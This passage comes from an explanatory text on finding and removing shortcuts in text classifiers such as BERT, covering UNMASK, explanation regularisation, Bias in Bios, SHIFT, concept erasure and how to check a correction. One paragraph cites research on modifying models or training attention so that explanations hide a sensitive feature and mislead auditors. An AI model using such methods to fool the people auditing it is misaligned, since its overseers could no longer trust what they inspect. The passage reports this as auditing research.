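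A list of single words could not show some of the patterns, such as sentence length and shared words. A strong association in the data does not mean the classifier uses it, and Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence of this. The example is weak because the change of 7.4 points is close to the change for negation, and with only 27 edited texts, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

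On film reviews, UNMASK selected groups of opinion words such as "superb" and "excellent". According to the editing test, BERT used none of the 13 groups that could be tested. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result, because those words express the opinion the classifier should recognise. But someone who removes "excellent" and keeps the review positive will probably add other praise, and the prediction would then stay the same even if the classifier had relied on "excellent". None of the ten patterns selected for IMDB was a numerical rating, although Ebert and colleagues had found that ratings are common in that collection and that BERT relies on them.

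On online comments labelled toxic or harmless, UNMASK found that BERT and RoBERTa used all ten selected patterns. Six of the patterns contained identity terms, covering all eight of the collection's identity groups except "male" and "female". Removing these terms lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 percentage points. These figures are upper limits on each pattern's effect, because the edits removed several patterns at once when they occurred together.

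The patterns also helped to correct the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to form equal-sized groups of comments and retrained only BERT's last layer. Worst-group accuracy, measured on the worst-scoring combination of identity and label, rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to the 70.1% an earlier study achieved with human-labelled groups. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. When ten words with a strong statistical association, all of them insults, replaced the patterns, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%. With another correction method, however, the insults gave a better result than UNMASK's patterns, 69.3% compared with 66.0%.

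One run on the sentence pairs cost about $9.54 in language-model fees. A reviewer checked 100 edited texts and judged that 94 had kept their true label. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) divides shortcuts into occurrence, style and concept. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that UNMASK, which is code-based, cannot detect shortcuts that depend on style, topic or meaning.

UNMASK also relies on a person to decide whether a pattern is spurious. In the online comments, removing derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any pattern on BERT, lowering the probability of toxicity by 66.8 points. The program listed these terms as a shortcut, along with the names of religious and ethnic groups. The editing test shows that the classifier depends on both, but most people would want it to ignore the group names and keep using the insults.

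## Checks on whether a corrected model has stopped using the shortcut

After retraining, the marked word will probably have a score near 0 in the new list. This is weak evidence that the classifier has stopped using the shortcut, because training adjusted the classifier to lower that score. Measurements that training did not target are more informative.

### Did the classifier change, or only its scores?

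Explanation regularization assumes that a classifier whose word scores match a person's choices also uses the words that person chose. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested this assumption in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained BigBird on the SST film reviews with annotators' highlights as targets, then scored the words with several methods, including some not used in training. If the classifier relied more on the highlighted words, those methods should have shown it too.

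Each classifier had a penalty on one of three scores. The simplest was attention in the last layer, but by that layer the network has already mixed information between words. Suppose that in a lower layer, the position of "film" gives 40% of its attention to "Spielberg", and that the last layer attends only to "film". The last-layer score of "Spielberg" is then 0, although information about the name still reaches the output. The second score, attention rollout, multiplies the weights along such a path and gives "Spielberg" 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. Rollout also counts the direct connections between layers, which this example leaves out. The third score, input times gradient, also covers the whole network.

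The independent checks included DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through every layer. Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement between word scores and the highlights as the percentage chance that a highlighted word scores higher than an unhighlighted one. Scores unrelated to the highlights would get 50%.

In ordinary training, they added the explanation loss to the task loss with a weight between 0.6 and 1.4. In a strict version, training had to keep the explanation loss below a limit *b*:

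$$\min L_{\text{task}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{ER}} \le b .$$

They set *b* close to the lowest explanation loss the network could reach when trained on that loss alone. In the table, the agreement figures are for SST, and the last column averages the F1 scores on four outside collections of reviews over 15 training runs.

| Penalised score | Training | Agreement, penalised score | Agreement, DecompX | F1 on outside reviews |
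|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 57.5 | 90.1 |
| Last-layer attention | Ordinary | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.8 | 91.0 |
| Attention rollout | Ordinary | 27.9 → 28.7 | 57.4 | 90.9 |
| Input times gradient | Ordinary | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.6 | 90.4 |
| Last-layer attention | Strict | 35.6 → 87.6 | 56.8 | 89.8 |
| Attention rollout | Strict | 27.9 → 89.1 | 81.3 | 88.1 |
| Input times gradient | Strict | 50.7 → 81.5 | 64.8 | 82.0 |

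Penalising last-layer attention made the attention scores match the highlights much more closely, but the DecompX scores hardly changed. Training had apparently adjusted the last layer to reduce the penalty, while the layers below kept using the same words. When the penalty was applied to either of the two scores that cover the whole network, ordinary training barely changed that score. Giving the penalty a much larger weight lowered the explanation loss but raised the task loss.

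Only the strict version with one of those two scores clearly increased the classifier's reliance on the highlighted words, and that version did worse on outside reviews. The small gains from ordinary training therefore don't seem to come from greater reliance on those words. Ferreira and colleagues point out that much of the average gain came from fewer very bad runs. On the long film reviews, for example, penalising attention reduced the standard deviation between runs from 4.4 points to 2.4. Penalising input times gradient raised the average there by only 0.1 points, although Joshi and colleagues had found a gain of 5.7 points over three runs.

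The experiment used one model and one task, and its marks identified words to use rather than words to ignore. A target of 0 for one name constrains a network much less than a target for every word in a review. Liu and Avci's penalty did change predictions, at least in short sentences such as "I am gay". The experiment's result is still a reason for caution about XMD, whose gradient scores resemble the score that ordinary training hardly changed.

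*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that three kinds of added training constraint made attention look more like human reasoning. Training aimed to increase that resemblance, so the improvement doesn't show whether a model has stopped using a shortcut. Some instructions to annotators may also have made classification worse.

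Researchers have also deliberately made explanation scores misrepresent which features a model uses. *You shouldn't trust me* (2020) describes a way to modify a trained model, with little loss of accuracy, to hide its use of a sensitive feature from many popular explanation methods. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes a similar method, applied during training, that produces attention weights that could mislead an auditor.

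### What remained after deleting gender words

After a word is deleted from every text, other words can still carry the same information. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) measured how much gender information remained in 397,340 online biographies after the researchers deleted each person's first name and eleven gendered words, such as "she", "his" and "mr". The classifiers had to identify each person's occupation from 28 possibilities, so the researchers also left out the opening sentence, which names the occupation.

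They then trained other classifiers to predict gender from the cleaned biographies, using equal numbers of men and women from each of 21 occupations. A bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and a recurrent neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. So many words correlated somewhat with gender that deleting them all would not have been feasible.

These figures show that the text still reveals gender, but an occupation classifier might not use that information. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also compared how often the classifiers recognised women and men in the same occupation *y*:

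$$\text{Gap}_y = P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{woman},\, Y = y) - P(\hat Y = y \mid \text{man},\, Y = y),$$

where *Y* is the true occupation and *Ŷ* the predicted one. With the gender words present, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 54.5% of female surgeons and 71% of male ones, a gap of −16.5 points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those it recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would make the imbalance worse.

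Deleting the gender words narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy roughly unchanged, but the gaps remained very large in some occupations. Women still did worse in occupations with few women. The correlation between the gap and the share of women fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the bag of words and from 0.82 to 0.74 for the neural network, judging by the order in which the paper lists the values.

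The likely substitutes for the deleted words were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", which had the highest attention weights in the gender classifier. In every occupation, the occupation network gave "women" more attention weight when trained without the deleted words. Attention weights are imperfect evidence, but the remaining gaps support them here. Men and women can have different specialisations within an occupation, which may explain part of those gaps.

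De-Arteaga and colleagues also tested the networks on new biographies with the deleted words put back. The network trained without "she" gave the word more attention than the network trained with it. They attribute this to the pre-trained word vectors, which let the network treat a word missing from its training texts like similar words that were in them. This confirms the earlier warning that software which deletes a word from the training texts must also delete it from new ones.

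*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found the same kind of leftover information in German résumés written by language models. After the résumés were anonymised and gendered wording was replaced with neutral terms, a simple classifier could still predict gender with 82.5% accuracy for résumés from ChatGPT, 87.7% for Gemini and 67.0% for a smaller Qwen model. The most useful terms for predicting gender were gender-neutral ones. Information about ethnicity was weak in all the models' résumés, so the amount left over depends on the attribute as well as on which words are removed.

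A shortcut can also be spread across so many words that no list would remove it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audited a widely used collection of real and fake news articles. Deleting the 100 words that a logistic regression weighted most heavily lowered its F1 score from 0.981 to 0.960, and deleting 1,000 lowered it only to 0.926. The deleted words included "said", "getty" and the days of the week. The audit concludes that the classifier was recognising a style of writing. A user who marked "getty" in XMD would have been right to do so, but it would have had almost no effect on the classifier's reliance on style.

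### Removing a learned feature instead of a word

If many words carry the same signal, it may be easier to remove the features the network has built from them. FIND did this with some success for gender in biographies of surgeons and nurses. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested a more detailed version of this idea, called SHIFT, on a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses from the *Bias in Bios* collection. Gender predicted the label perfectly in this training set, so nothing in the labels indicated that the classifier should use profession instead.

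SHIFT uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the list of numbers **x** inside a language model as a sum of a few features:

$$\mathbf x = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,\mathbf v_i + \mathbf b + \boldsymbol\epsilon(\mathbf x).$$

Each **v**ᵢ is a direction that ideally stands for one pattern a person can understand, and *f*ᵢ, which is usually 0, is the strength of that pattern in the text. **b** is a constant, and **ε** is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Setting *f*ᵢ to 0 removes the feature for every text, just as a word-wide mark is meant to remove a word's influence in every text.

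Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and found 67 features that mattered to its predictions. They read passages that activated each feature and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including features for language associated with women. They switched these 55 off and, in one version, retrained the classifier afterward on the same biased biographies. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so if the classifier ignored gender, its predictions should match the person's gender 50% of the time.

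| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

This is good evidence that the classifier nearly stopped using gender, because the test measures its predictions on people for whom gender and profession point to different labels. The choice of unit mattered, since profession accuracy reached only 75.5% when the researchers switched off 55 individual neurons instead, even though they used gender labels to select them. However, the researchers judged the features themselves, and the test covered one pair of professions and a very small model. The autoencoder also missed 1–15% of the variation in **x**, which remains in the network, where nobody can inspect it.

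Later studies turned the experiment into a score for autoencoders:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where *A* is profession accuracy before and after the removal, or after training on balanced data. For SHIFT without retraining, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a language model, or with a program that picks the features most useful for predicting gender. *SAEBench* (2025) includes the score in a larger benchmark. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the biography test and reports that its own method needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT. Automatic selection makes such tests cheaper, but they say less about whether users could make the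 same choices.

Concept erasure works without a list of features. To erase gender, for example, software uses texts labelled for gender to transform the network's internal representation until gender is hard to predict from it. This can also destroy useful information. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), one setting left gender predictable with 56.8% accuracy and profession with 68.5%. A stronger setting lowered the accuracy for gender to 54.0%, but it also lowered the accuracy for profession to 54.2%.

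*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a better balance. After erasure, three kinds of classifier predicted gender with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. They predicted profession with 73.3% to 75.4% accuracy. The paper uses several kinds of classifier because one may miss information that another can find. On a different data set, one of them still beat guessing the most common class by 7.2 percentage points.

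The result of a check also depends on which texts it uses. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) notes that earlier studies often used the same texts to erase a concept and to train the classifier that looks for it. In that set-up, the erasure method LEACE is mathematically guaranteed to show no leakage. The paper therefore uses one set of texts to erase the concept, another to train the classifier and a third to test it.

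**Removing concepts can lead a model to use new ones.** A concept bottleneck model scores an input on a list of named concepts, then predicts the label from those scores alone. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to remove concepts that seemed irrelevant. All their tests used images, so they are only indirect evidence about text. In one test, models had to distinguish water birds from land birds in photographs where the background usually indicated the answer. The table shows accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background.

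| Model | Original | Concepts removed | Removed, then ordinary retraining | Removed, then CBDebug |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIP-Net | 71.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 79.4 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 25.8 | 13.9 | 33.2 | 51.9 |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and made the other model much worse, perhaps because that model started with only 10 to 30 concepts. Ordinary retraining on the same photographs then brought in new background concepts. For land birds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree" among the five most important concepts. SHIFT's retraining had no such effect, possibly because the researchers had already switched off nearly every feature that carried gender.

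CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's own method, uses the removed concepts to change the training data. It trains a small classifier to distinguish the real combinations of concept scores and labels from randomly shuffled ones. If η is the probability that an image's combination comes from the shuffled data, the image gets the weight

$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

A water bird on water is typical of the real data, so its η might be 0.2 and its weight 0.25. A water bird on land might have an η of 0.8 and a weight of 4, so it counts 16 times as much. CBDebug also pastes or blends removed concepts into some of the typical images. The gains were larger than with ordinary retraining, though the result for the second model varied by 16 points between sessions.

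### How to check a correction

Someone who has removed "Spielberg" can combine these methods into a practical check. The check requires texts that were not in the training data and a saved copy of the uncorrected classifier for comparison.

**Delete or swap the word.** For each of *n* reviews that mention "Spielberg", make a copy *x*′ without the name or with another name in its place. The average change in the classifier's output is

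$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |f(x_i) - f(x_i')| .$$

The absolute value keeps rises and falls from cancelling out. Any edit can change the output a little, so the user should also swap an unimportant word and compare the two averages.

Swapping a word usually leaves a more natural sentence than deleting it, and the most demanding test is to swap in a name that the classifier associates with the opposite label. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) ran this test on film reviews. When 1% of the training reviews contained an actor's name that went with one label, the classifier misclassified every test review in which the name pointed to the wrong label. Even a name in 0.1% of the reviews had a significant effect, so rare words are worth checking too.

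When the shortcut is not a single word, a language model can edit the text, as in Ravuru and Srivastava's tests. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) instructs the model to change only the parts that express the shortcut. Someone should still read a sample of the edits to check that the true label has not changed.

**Test on data where the correlation is broken.** *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation* assumes that the test data differ from the training data only in the association between shortcut and label. A test set for "Spielberg" can break that association by having equal numbers of positive and negative reviews with the name, and the same without it. Ordinary held-back reviews will rarely contain enough negative ones about Spielberg films, so the user may have to collect more. Invented accuracies for four such groups show why this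 test is necessary even if the swap has no effect:

| Reviews | Before correction | Successful correction | "Steven" as substitute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive, with "Spielberg" | 98 | 91 | 97 |
| Positive, without | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Negative, with "Spielberg" | 60 | 89 | 63 |
| Negative, without | 90 | 90 | 90 |

In the last column, the classifier no longer uses "Spielberg", so swapping that word alone doesn't change its predictions. But it still gets many negative reviews of Spielberg films wrong, because most of them also contain "Steven". With 100 reviews in a group, chance alone can easily move an accuracy of 90% by 6 points in either direction, and retraining adds further variation, so small differences mean little.

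**Rerunning the word list can reveal words that have replaced the shortcut.** The user should compare the new ranking with the old one and read examples for any word that has risen sharply. Ferreira and colleagues' results suggest ranking the words with a scoring method that the penalty did not target. De-Arteaga and colleagues' approach can add candidates that the list misses. For example, the user can delete "Spielberg" from all the reviews and train a simple classifier to predict which ones had contained it. The words this classifier relies on most, perhaps "Steven" or "Jaws", could replace the name as a shortcut.

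A candidate is a substitute only if the corrected classifier uses it, so each candidate needs the same swap test, run on reviews that weren't used to find it. The user can then mark the substitutes, retrain and repeat the checks. If new substitutes keep appearing, as they would with the fake news articles, marking more words is unlikely to help, and it is better to collect or reweight training texts to break the correlation.
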